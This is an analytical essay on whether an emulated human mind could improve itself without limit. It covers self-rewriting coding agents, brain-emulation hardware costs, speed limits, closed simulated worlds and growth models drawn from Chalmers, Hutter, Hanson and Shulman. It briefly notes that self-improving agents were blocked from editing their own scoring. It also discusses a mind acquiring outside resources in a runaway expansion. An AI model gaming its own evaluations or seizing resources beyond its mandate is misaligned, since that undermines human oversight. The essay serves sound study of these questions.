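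Scoring was also objective, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, and results are available within minutes. Rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task, so a better score was a fair sign that the agent had become better at modifying itself. In both projects the agents could not edit the scoring system, so they could not raise their scores by changing the standard. Failed changes also did little harm. Nearly half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly, and the system discarded them.

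Good suggestions are rare even under these conditions. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that their system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites of a research agent's code over eight days. The final agent matched or beat one that people had developed over two years. But testing each rewrite cost far more than proposing it, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that wrongly accepting even one can misdirect the later search. If the engineer's edits succeeded at the same rate, each success would cost her about $80 million in tests. Her rate would probably be lower, because the language models that proposed the rewrites had learned from a huge amount of human code, and there is no comparable library of successful brain edits.

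None of the three systems changed its underlying language model, either. They rewrote the surrounding code, which controls what the model reads, which tools it uses and how often it tries again. The equivalent for the engineer would be improving her notes, software and working habits without changing her synaptic settings. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that an emulated person could search for better ways of working, but much weaker evidence that she could find changes that would improve her brain.

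To search for a good change, she would need a substitute for a programming benchmark. She could start with mathematics and programming problems that have checkable answers, and people outside the simulation could keep the answers where she can't edit them. She could also give each edited copy a month to learn an unfamiliar subject, then compare it with an unedited copy. A single score wouldn't be enough to judge every edit, since an edit might improve her mathematics but damage her judgement of people.

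Runaway growth depends on her ability to improve minds, which is harder to test than any of these. To find out whether an edit makes her better at it, she would have to let the edited copy run its own search and see what it found. If that search took 100 month-long tests, it would cost about $580 million, and running the same search with an unedited copy for comparison would cost another $580 million.

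## The hardware an emulation needs and how fast it could run

The cost of the engineer's search depends on two assumptions from the 2026 assessment on LessWrong, that running her costs $40,000 an hour and that she lives five times as fast as people outside the simulation. Either could be badly wrong, because nobody knows how much of a brain a computer has to simulate.

### Why estimates differ so widely

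Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing demands of emulating a human brain at several levels of detail. In their estimates, an operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication.

| What the model tracks | Operations a second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Voltages within each part of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
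| Small molecules within each part | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| States and positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1 billion |

For the third row, they divide the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, each so short that the voltage is nearly the same throughout. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, which gives a total of 10²² operations a second. Most of their workshop's participants thought an emulation would likely need a level of detail between the second row and the fourth, and the computing required still differs by a factor of ten million across that range.

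In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded that the lowest figure, 10¹⁵ operations a second, is probably enough to do what the human brain does, given the right software. That software could use any method and wouldn't have to emulate the engineer's brain. Carlsmith's figure suggests that intelligence may not require most of the calculation in a detailed brain model, but a modeller couldn't use it to work out which parts of her brain to leave out.

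### From operations to chips

Zanichelli and colleagues use two reference models. In the simpler one, a neuron adds up its inputs, the total decays over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses weaken with use and then recover. The 2026 assessment uses the detailed model to estimate a price. Its author describes the calculations as rough and made them with help from Claude, an AI model. The arithmetic is easy to check, but several of the input values are guesses.

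At each step of 0.1 milliseconds, a synapse takes about 8 operations. With 10,000 steps a second and 170 trillion synapses, running at human speed takes

8 × 10,000 × 1.7 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

operations a second. The neurons add only 3 × 10¹⁷, or 2 per cent.

Nvidia's H100 AI chip performs about 67 trillion such operations a second, so running the model at human speed would take about 209,000 of them. The H100's advertised speed is far higher, but it applies to multiplying dense tables of numbers, a method that doesn't suit the brain's sparse wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues use the higher speed when they judge the model to be within reach of Colossus, the AI company xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 67 trillion operations a second per chip, Colossus could run the model at only about half of human speed.

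Even that assumes the chips can fetch data quickly enough. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to move 27 billion billion bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second, so this would take nine million chips, or perhaps 900,000 if the program reused data it had already fetched.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so nearly all updates to a synapse happen when no spike has arrived. Between spikes, a synapse's values decay along a known curve. An event-driven program therefore updates the synapse only when a spike arrives, by calculating how far its values have decayed. Each update takes about 100 operations, so at one spike a second a synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000.

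The assessment estimates that the whole simulation would need only 10 to 50 times less computing, because spikes affect synapses scattered across memory and have to travel between chips. Sandberg and Bostrom were more doubtful about event-driven programs. A neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so there is almost no idle time to skip. The assessment avoids this problem by updating synapses only when spikes arrive but neurons at every step.

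### What learning adds

Neither reference model can form lasting memories, so the assessment adds long-term plasticity. Most of this takes little computing. Spike-timing rules apply only when neurons fire, and the program can update slow changes, such as the growth of new synapses, once a second or less often. The exception is calcium, whose level in a synapse changes continuously and helps determine how the synapse's strength changes. The assessment's central guess is that plasticity doubles the computing needed for each synapse, but the factor could be about five if calcium needs a thousand updates a second.

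Plasticity also roughly doubles the memory needed. Besides each synapse's strength, the emulation has to store traces of recent spikes, the synapse's calcium level and whether a recent change is becoming permanent. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up about 5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

Storing some numbers with fewer digits brings the total to between 3 and 5 petabytes. This requires care in a brain that learns, because rounding can erase small changes. Just above 1, the standard 16-bit format can only represent numbers about 0.001 apart. If an experience strengthened a synapse from 1 to 1.0004, the computer would round the result back to 1, and the synapse would remain unchanged even after a thousand repetitions.

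After these adjustments, the emulation needs between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, which about 5,000 H100s could supply. But each chip has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the emulation's 3.5 petabytes takes about 44,000 chips. Memory therefore determines the size of the machine, and most of the chips' computing capacity goes unused.

The assessment gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. They hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the central figure depends on modellers being able to delete many of the weakest synapses, perhaps half, without harming the mind. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model, and it seems especially risky for someone meant to learn for fifty years, since a synapse that is weak today might strengthen to store a memory next year. If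 she keeps all her synapses, she needs about 40,000 chips at $80,000 an hour, and the searches in the previous section also cost twice as much.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, similarly said it expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre and to be a few decades away. This does not independently confirm the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote that report.

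### How fast she could live

Each step of the simulation starts from the result of the one before, so a computer has to calculate the steps one at a time. To run the engineer at N times human speed, it has to complete each 0.1-millisecond step in 100/N microseconds (millionths of a second). That is 20 microseconds at five times human speed and 10 at ten times.

With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons. A five-compartment neuron takes about 345 operations per step, and an H100 can do about 130 trillion a second with the shorter numbers. The neurons alone therefore take

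4.3 million × 345 / 130 trillion ≈ 11 microseconds

At five times human speed, this leaves 9 microseconds for updating synapses and sending spikes between chips. At ten times, the computer runs out of time before it has sent any spikes. The assessment therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. The engineer in the original story lived fifty years in one laboratory year, which would allow only 2 microseconds per step. At five times human speed, her fifty years would take ten years and cost about $3.5 billion.

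The laboratory could buy more chips and give each one fewer neurons, but Amdahl's law limits how much this helps. If a share p of the work can be divided among k times as many chips and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose the 11 microseconds of neuron calculations can be divided among more chips and the other 9 can't, so p is 0.55. Twice as many chips make the machine 1.38 times as fast, which takes the engineer from five times human speed to 6.9. Ten times as many chips take her to 9.9, and even unlimited chips would take her only to about 11.

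Treating the 9 microseconds as fixed is probably too pessimistic. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a human-scale simulation on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, that takes advantage of the time a spike needs to travel along a nerve fibre. Because of this delay, the message that represents the spike doesn't have to arrive by the next step. The average delay in their model is 76 steps, so the program can send most messages while the processors do other calculations.

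The limit still appeared with enough processors. A simulation of half a brain ran on 9,216 of LineShine's nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine, and then on 18,432. Doubling the nodes made the simulation only about 1.5 times as fast, because the calculations now finished before the communication between nodes did.

Much higher speeds look out of reach for machines of this kind. A message takes about a microsecond to make a single hop across LineShine's network, and at 100 times human speed each step lasts only a microsecond. Feygin and colleagues imagined an emulation that does hours of human thinking in a fraction of a second, which means running at least 3,600 times faster than a human. Each step would then last at most 28 billionths of a second. Light travels only about eight metres in that time, so a signal could not cross a large machine hall within one step.

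### Different chips and simpler neurons

These limits depend on the neuron model. The detailed reference model uses one based on the work of Hodgkin and Huxley, whose equations take about 1,200 operations per millisecond for a single compartment. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a much simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich that takes 13 operations and reproduces just as many types of firing pattern. If it were accurate enough, the neuron calculations would take well under one microsecond per step instead of 11, and communication would become the main limit on speed. The engineer would need about as many chips as before, since her synapses would still fill the memory, but she would think faster. She would also lose some ways to edit herself. Izhikevich's model has no ion channels, so she couldn't imitate a drug by changing one.

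Modeling each neuron in more detail would slow her down. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a very realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. With 100 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neuron calculations would take about 230 microseconds per step on the same chips, and she would run at less than half human speed.

Chips with more memory would make the engineer cheaper to run but not necessarily faster. If each chip had three times the memory and did arithmetic at the same speed, the laboratory would need a third as many chips. Each chip would then handle three times as many neurons, and the engineer would slow to below three times human speed.

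Neuromorphic chips, which borrow from the brain's design, keep memory close to the processors and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such systems, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of them to match the human brain's neuron count and about 1,300 to match its synapse count. Zanichelli and colleagues add that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to adapt to this approach because their voltages keep changing between spikes.

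Hardware will improve, but probably more slowly than the headline speeds of new chips suggest. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates compound to about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. An emulation depends heavily on memory speed and link capacity, the two that grow more slowly.

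### The largest simulations so far

Several teams have already run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain. The best-known recent one, published in a journal in 2024, used 14,012 graphics chips. An earlier account, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), reports that simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and up to 119 seconds, or about 1/120 of real-time speed, when they fired faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an older run on an IBM supercomputer, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of the human cerebellum.

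| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time for one second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 seconds |
| Cerebellum on Japan's K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 578 seconds |
| Brain model on 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |
| CerebroSim on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated |

At the best speed in the table, the engineer's fifty years would take 3,250 years. Reaching five times human speed would require a 325-fold speedup. Newer chips and event-driven programs could provide much of that, but the assessment's speed is only a calculation, and no human-scale run has come close to it. Smaller models have run faster. *Digital Twin Brain* mentions a simulated cat-sized cerebellum with a billion neurons that ran in real time in 2019.

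CerebroSim, which has the most synapses in the table, shows that a brain model may use only a small fraction of a machine's power. It sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 per cent of the theoretical peak of the nodes it ran on. Messages between processors averaged 357 bytes, while network links of this kind work best with several thousand bytes at a time.

CerebroSim can also save memory by discarding its randomly drawn synapses and regenerating the same ones from a short seed whenever a neuron fires. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about a fifth. The method wouldn't work for the engineer, because her synapses hold forty years of experience and no short seed would reproduce them. It also requires synapses that never change, like those in CerebroSim. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological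 evidence to set its rules across the whole brain.

The human-scale runs all use simple neurons. Feng and colleagues cite a more detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex from November 2025. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and used 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, one of Japan's largest supercomputers. A human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons. Large simulations that include learning are smaller still. Sandberg and Bostrom describe one from 2007 that had 8 million simple neurons and a spike-timing learning rule and ran at a tenth of real-time speed.

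### Speed, copies and size

With ten times as many chips, the laboratory could run the engineer faster. In the example above, she would go from five times human speed to just under ten. Her mind would be the same, but she would finish her work sooner, and that work might include designing better computers.

The laboratory could instead run ten copies of her. The copies would not need to exchange spikes, so Amdahl's law would not slow them down, and together they would do ten times as much work. The assessment puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. That would be enough for 2,000 emulations if people used the chips for nothing else, or for 20 if emulations got 1 per cent of them. None of the copies would be cleverer than the original. They would be well suited to testing a list of edits, but would help less with a problem in which each idea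 depends on the last.

Only a larger brain would change the mind itself, and it is much easier to use extra hardware to run a larger brain at the same speed than to run the same brain faster. Feng and colleagues increased the number of nodes from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the model in proportion. The main part of the simulation ran at 91 per cent efficiency, so a network 128 times as large took only slightly longer to simulate.

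The hardware for a modest enlargement would also be cheap. An extra 1 per cent of neocortex would add 1.6 trillion synapses. At about 20 bytes each, they would fill about 400 chips, which would cost $800 an hour in total to rent. The laboratory could rent those chips in an afternoon, but it would still need to know how to wire the new neurons.

Disk storage alone provides none of these things. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 5-petabyte copy of the engineer would cost about $100,000 a month, which is less than it costs to run her for three hours. The laboratory could therefore afford many backups, but a stored brain does nothing until processors run it. A bigger disk wouldn't speed up a running copy either. Disks are also too slow to replace the fast memory. A hard disk takes around 10 milliseconds to find a piece of data, and in that time an emulation running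 at human speed has to complete 100 steps.

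## What a simulated world can and cannot supply

The engineer has a workshop in her simulated world, so she might try to get around the shortage of hardware by building a computer there. She could make chips from simulated silicon, fill a simulated warehouse with them and use them to run a larger version of her own brain. The chips would give correct answers, but they would add no computing power, because the host computer has to perform every operation they seem to perform, plus the extra operations needed to simulate them.

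### A computer inside a computer

Suppose the host can do 1,000 units of work a second. Simulating one subjective second takes 160 units for the engineer's brain and 40 for her surroundings, so she runs at 1,000/200, or five times human speed. She then builds a computer that does 20 units of useful work per subjective second. If the host needs ten units to simulate each of those, the computer adds 200 units. Each subjective second now takes 400 units, and she slows to 2.5 times human speed.

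She would not notice, since her surroundings slow down with her, but the people outside get half as much of her thinking each year.

Let B be the work the host does per second, M and W the costs of her mind and her surroundings, C the useful work of her computer, and k the overhead, with M, W and C all measured per subjective second. Then

speed = B / (M + W + kC)

and the simulated computer delivers C × speed units in each second of outside time. However many machines she builds, that total never reaches B/k, which is 100 units here. A warehouse of a hundred such machines would deliver 99 units a second, and she would be living at a twentieth of human speed.

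The tenfold overhead is an assumption. It could run into the thousands if the simulated world reproduced every transistor. Programmers could reduce it to almost nothing by running the simulated machine's programs directly on the host's processors, as cloud companies do with virtual machines. Her computer would then use about 20 units instead of 200, still drawn from the same 1,000, and she would run at 4.5 times human speed.

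The computer may still be worth having. When she does long division in her head, the host uses an enormous number of operations to simulate her neurons, while a program needs very few for the same calculation. If she hands her arithmetic to the program, the host can do more with the same number of operations. On fixed hardware, all growth has to come from removing waste like this, and the amount of waste is limited.

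Chalmers likewise expects the host's speed and capacity to limit the growth of superhuman intelligence that arises within a simulated world. He adds that if the host computes minds separately from their surroundings, the inhabitants won't find their own brains by examining their world, and would need special access to change those brains.

### Progress by two clocks

Because the host can slow the engineer's subjective time, her progress may look quite different to her than to people in the laboratory. Suppose she learns to enlarge her brain usefully and doubles its size at the end of every ten years of her life. Each doubling also doubles the computation needed to run her, so on the same hardware she runs at half the speed. If she starts at five times human speed, her first decade takes two years outside, and the next three take four, eight and sixteen. After four decades her brain is 16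 times its original size, and 30 years have passed in the laboratory. Her brain has grown exponentially in her own time but linearly in laboratory time, by an average of one original brain's worth of tissue every two years.

The opposite can happen if the laboratory keeps improving the host. Suppose her ability rises by a steady 8 per cent in each year of her life, and she runs at 2.5 times human speed in the first outside year, five times in the second and ten in the third. The laboratory then sees yearly gains of 21, 47 and 116 per cent. All the acceleration comes from the people upgrading the machine, although it looks like runaway self-improvement. To tell whether her improvements help her make further improvements, one has to measure her progress in her own time. Someone outside who has to react to her would care more about her progress in the laboratory's time.

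A well-known argument for runaway growth depends on this difference between clocks. *Can Intelligence Explode?* traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quotes a summary by Yudkowsky. If people double the speed of computers every two years, then researchers who run on those computers will still need two subjective years for each doubling. In outside time, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. The argument also requires factories to keep up with the chip designers, and a closed simulated world has no factories that can make real chips.

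### Insiders and outsiders

Hutter asks who would see an intelligence explosion in a virtual world of emulated people. If that world's computing power is fixed, he expects its inhabitants to keep producing inventions, fashions and art, with perhaps an occasional sudden upheaval or collapse. An intelligence explosion "seems implausible" to him there, even with better algorithms.

If extra computing speeds up the whole world evenly, the inhabitants could notice the change only by looking outside the simulation, where everyone would seem to slow down. Adding more inhabitants would not make any of them more intelligent, but it might make the society as a whole more intelligent, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter isn't sure that a society keeps getting more intelligent as it grows, and sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how good it is.

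Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers of fixed efficiency take up more and more matter. An outward explosion threatens people outside the simulation because it competes with them for resources. In an inward explosion, outsiders could at first record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually the activity might look like noise, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data.

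The engineer is far from that point. At five times human speed, she is awake for about 80 hours in each outside day, and ten people working eight-hour shifts could watch all of it. They might not follow her mathematics, but they would have the same trouble with a living mathematician.

Hutter also asks what happens when only one side of an interaction speeds up. If the engineer runs ten times faster while her workshop stays the same, she can think ten times as long about each result, but she gets less information per hour of thought. If the workshop speeds up instead, she has more results and less time to consider each. Either change could improve her decisions up to some limit, so Hutter finds it hard to draw a clear line between a faster mind and a more intelligent one.

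The limit depends partly on how rich the world is. In a world with only noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and after that more speed or cleverness doesn't help. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by checking every line of play is infeasible, so a player can keep improving without ever reaching it. A simulated world with a mathematics library is at least as rich as chess, and the engineer would not run out of hard problems.

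Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale of possible intelligence, but he is unsure whether there is enough room above them for anything that deserves to be called an explosion. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson notes the same uncertainty about whether minds can be much more intelligent than ours, not just faster. Hutter's scepticism about an explosion on fixed hardware is a judgement rather than a proof, and whether he is right depends largely on how far a mind can get by thinking alone.

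### What thinking alone can discover

An emulated brain can make a lot of progress in mathematics inside a simulation. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. Three weeks later the company announced results on how waves concentrate, the limits of efficient computation and the mathematical foundations of particle physics.

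None of these proofs required a physical experiment, but they did require computing power, in very different amounts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the first batch averaged about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial service. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents and spent "millions of dollars" on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which it solved in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In a closed world, that computing would use part of the host's capacity.

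Mathematics also provides reliable feedback inside a closed world. A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper. The engineer could check her proofs with a program that accepts only valid steps, which would work just as well on a simulated computer. She couldn't use it to find out which theorems matter, though. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's later manuscripts "raw research data" and says that OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

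The October results also suggest that there is more room for better algorithms than many experts had assumed. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the number of steps needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with its size. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists faster methods for multiplying whole numbers and for Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies. Another method multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37. For tables with a million rows, that is about a fifth as many steps, ignoring fixed overhead, which can be enormous in methods of this kind.

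A closed world with a fixed host could therefore get more out of the same chips. But this method would do little for the engineer, because simulating her sparse wiring involves few large tables to multiply. She would have to find better ways to simulate neurons or to think with them.

The AI systems behind these proofs weren't in a closed world either. They had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics, and people had chosen many of the problems. The engineer would also start with a library, so the comparison is fair if that library is good.

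### What has to come from outside

The same method doesn't work for physics. If the engineer builds a particle accelerator in her workshop, it will produce whatever results the programmers' rules imply. Hutter lists new physics among the things that would be hard or impossible to discover in a virtual world. Inhabitants who knew their world's code would have a complete theory of that world but might still know nothing new about the universe that contains the host.

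One of the October results concerns the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, as a well-defined mathematical object. The engineer could in principle prove such a theorem at her desk, but she could not prove that real quarks obey the theory. If the theory does not determine the quarks' masses, she could not work those out by thought either, because people had to measure them.

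Information theory makes this exact. Let X be some fact about the outside world, S₀ the state of the closed world when it starts, and Sₜ its state at any later time. If I(X; S) is the number of bits that S reveals about X, then

I(X; Sₜ) ≤ I(X; S₀)

because the host calculates the later state from the earlier one without consulting anything outside. Random numbers don't help, unless they somehow depend on X. Suppose two theories of how living synapses store memories fit everything in the library equally well. The engineer could design an experiment to decide between them, but if she ran it on her own synapses, she would only learn which theory her modellers had used.

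This limit is less strict than it sounds, because the closed world starts with several petabytes of data, including her whole brain model, and she might extract far more from that than its makers ever did. To improve herself, she mainly needs facts about the emulation. If her modellers got a learning rule wrong, she runs on the wrong rule and can study it directly. The lack of data on other people's brains would limit her more. She can't find out how a great mathematician's cortex differs from hers unless the library includes a scan of one, and she can't tell whether an edit that works on her would work on anyone else.

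AI already helps scientists study real brains, but it relies on data from physical experiments. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes how researchers used thousands of AI agents to analyse data from earlier experiments on millions of mouse brain cells. The analysis took 32 minutes. The agents linked the effects of disrupted genes to the scientific literature and proposed mechanisms, but scientists still have to test these proposals. A closed simulation could hold the data and perhaps repeat the analysis, but the proposals would still have to be tested in real mice.

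More intelligence may not compensate for missing measurements. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala gives the example of weather forecasting, where small errors in the initial observations grow until the forecast is useless. If errors doubled every two days, observations ten times as precise would extend a forecast by almost a week. A more intelligent forecaster with the old observations could correct mistakes in the model, but the errors in those observations would still eventually make the forecast useless.

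### Three set-ups

How much of the claim holds depends on what can pass between the simulated world and the outside. In a closed world with fixed hardware, the engineer can become far more skilled, prove theorems, and edit her brain if she has the access and the knowledge. She can also look for ways to do the same thinking with less computation. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ operations a second could do what a brain does, the hardware that runs her at human speed could in principle support several hundred minds of similar ability, though they would no longer be emulations. That would be eight to ten doublings, which might come faster and faster until no more efficiency could be gained.

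Whether such a limited burst counts as an intelligence explosion depends partly on the definition. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from a technology think tank, points out that Good's original idea was more about how an explosion starts than how far it eventually goes. Fixed hardware doesn't rule out an explosion if a quick rise from human level to well above it is enough, but it does rule out growth without a foreseeable end.

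If the world stays closed but its operators add hardware, the engineer and her operators together could achieve much larger growth, but its pace would depend on people outside and their budget. At the chip counts given earlier, doubling her hardware eleven times would take every AI chip in the world. The operators also need time to buy and install the chips for each expansion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't become infinite by a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. Adding 20,000 chips is unlikely to become that fast.

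A mind with outside data and the means to obtain resources faces neither restriction. The engineer could commission experiments on real brains, send chip designs to a factory and buy more computers with what she earned. Every version of the claim, including runaway growth, remains possible here if the edits exist and each one makes the next easier to find. But the simulated world would then provide little more than a place for her to live, and an AI system that had never been a brain could use the same data, factories and money. She would also have to wait for physical processes that don't speed up when she does. At five times human speed, a one-month experiment on living neurons takes five months by her clock, and longer on a faster host.

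## Whether improvements would compound

Suppose the engineer has a good learning rule, access to her own files, adequate hardware and a supply of edits that work. She will then improve, perhaps for a long time, but her self-improvement will become runaway only if the gains compound.

### A simple model of growth

Let A be her ability, starting at 1, and suppose it grows according to

dA/dt = A^φ / T

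where t is subjective time and T, the time constant, sets the overall pace. The returns exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly the speed of improvement depends on the ability she has already reached. If φ is 0, doubling her ability doesn't change how fast she adds to it. If φ is 1, she adds to it twice as fast, so her yearly percentage gain stays the same. If φ is 1.5, she adds to it 2.8 times as fast, and her percentage gain rises. Growth is runaway only if φ is above 1.

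After ten time constants, her ability reaches 36 if φ is 0.5 and about 22,000 if φ is 1. If φ is 1.5, the formula gives infinity after only two. With a time constant of 13 years, she gains about 8 per cent in her first year whatever φ is:

| φ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.42 | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.47 | 6.8 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 676 | Infinite from year 26 |

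After five years of self-editing, the fastest and slowest cases differ by less than 10 per cent. The laboratory could tell them apart only with a very good test of ability, and by the time the difference was obvious, the engineer in the last row might be hard to keep up with.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must stop describing her at some point. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model projected that this accelerating growth would make the population infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

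If K is the highest ability that the hardware and the laws of physics allow, multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/K) slows growth as she approaches K. With φ at 1.5, her percentage growth then rises until she reaches a third of K and falls after that. If K is 300, she becomes a hundred times as able before her percentage growth starts to fall, but if K is 3, it falls from the start and there is no runaway phase. Hutter's doubt about how much room there is above human intelligence therefore matters even if φ is high.

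The model also assumes that ability has a scale on which "twice as able" means something. IQ doesn't provide one, since a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Chalmers notes that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. If φ is 1, for instance, A grows exponentially but its logarithm grows only linearly.

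Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it, citing a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

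Research output is probably the most useful scale here. The engineer's ability is 2 if she finds in one year the improvements that would have taken her original self two years. The scale stops working in the most interesting case, when she finds things her original self would never have found.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turns Good's idea of machines that design better machines into a chain, starting with the first mind more intelligent than any human. Suppose this mind is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, and that it and every later mind can create one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Intelligence then eventually exceeds any fixed level. At 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

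The argument depends mainly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't quite imply runaway growth. If every generation takes two subjective years, the hundredfold increase takes 98 years and the percentage gain never rises, which corresponds to a φ of 1. For φ to exceed 1, the percentage gains have to get larger or the generations shorter. Chalmers suspects that a 10 per cent gain in ability would lead to a next gain of significantly more than 10 per cent.

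Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural objection. If each gain were only half the size of the last, the engineer's ability would level off. He replies that small differences between designers seem to produce large differences between their designs. Alan Turing's brain, for example, was much like the average person's, but he helped to invent the computer.

Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high over dozens of generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that more intelligence makes someone better at design either. These objections seem right to me, but they show only that the example doesn't support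 the thesis, which could still be true.

The engineer's intelligence or her design ability could easily improve without the other. Chalmers allows for this by restating the argument in terms of any ability that amplifies itself, plus other abilities that increase with it. For her, the self-amplifying ability would have to be skill at improving brains. An edit that made her a much better mathematician would compound only if it also helped her find more edits.

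In a later reply to critics, Chalmers says that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley. Because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, and Chalmers suggests that the brain's limited capacity may inevitably bring diminishing returns. Designers of AI can answer that they aren't limited to a human brain, but the engineer is until she learns how to change hers.

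Chalmers also suggests that even if minds can't become much more intelligent, speed and numbers might produce something close to superintelligence, such as a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. That would mean running them at about 158 million times human speed. The engineer runs at about five times human speed on the hardware described earlier.

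### Hanson and Shulman on emulated engineers

In 2008 Hanson and Shulman disagreed about what would happen once a project had a working emulation. Hanson expected its staff to try many ways to cut corners in the software while checking that the emulation stayed sane. He thought they would easily find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude, but that further gains would soon become hard to find, and that most would come from many small improvements.

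Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that the project could emulate its own engineers. Once running a copy cost less than a skilled worker's wage, progress would be limited by computing hardware rather than the number of experts. A government could supply that hardware by handing over much of its country's server capacity. Millions of copies could then work on the software, and every gain in efficiency would let the same hardware run more of them.

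Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge s is the total number of researcher-years spent so far, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

because h × e researchers are at work at any time. Shulman argues that too little hardware would slow self-improvement to a crawl, while ten times more than steady growth requires would set off an explosion.

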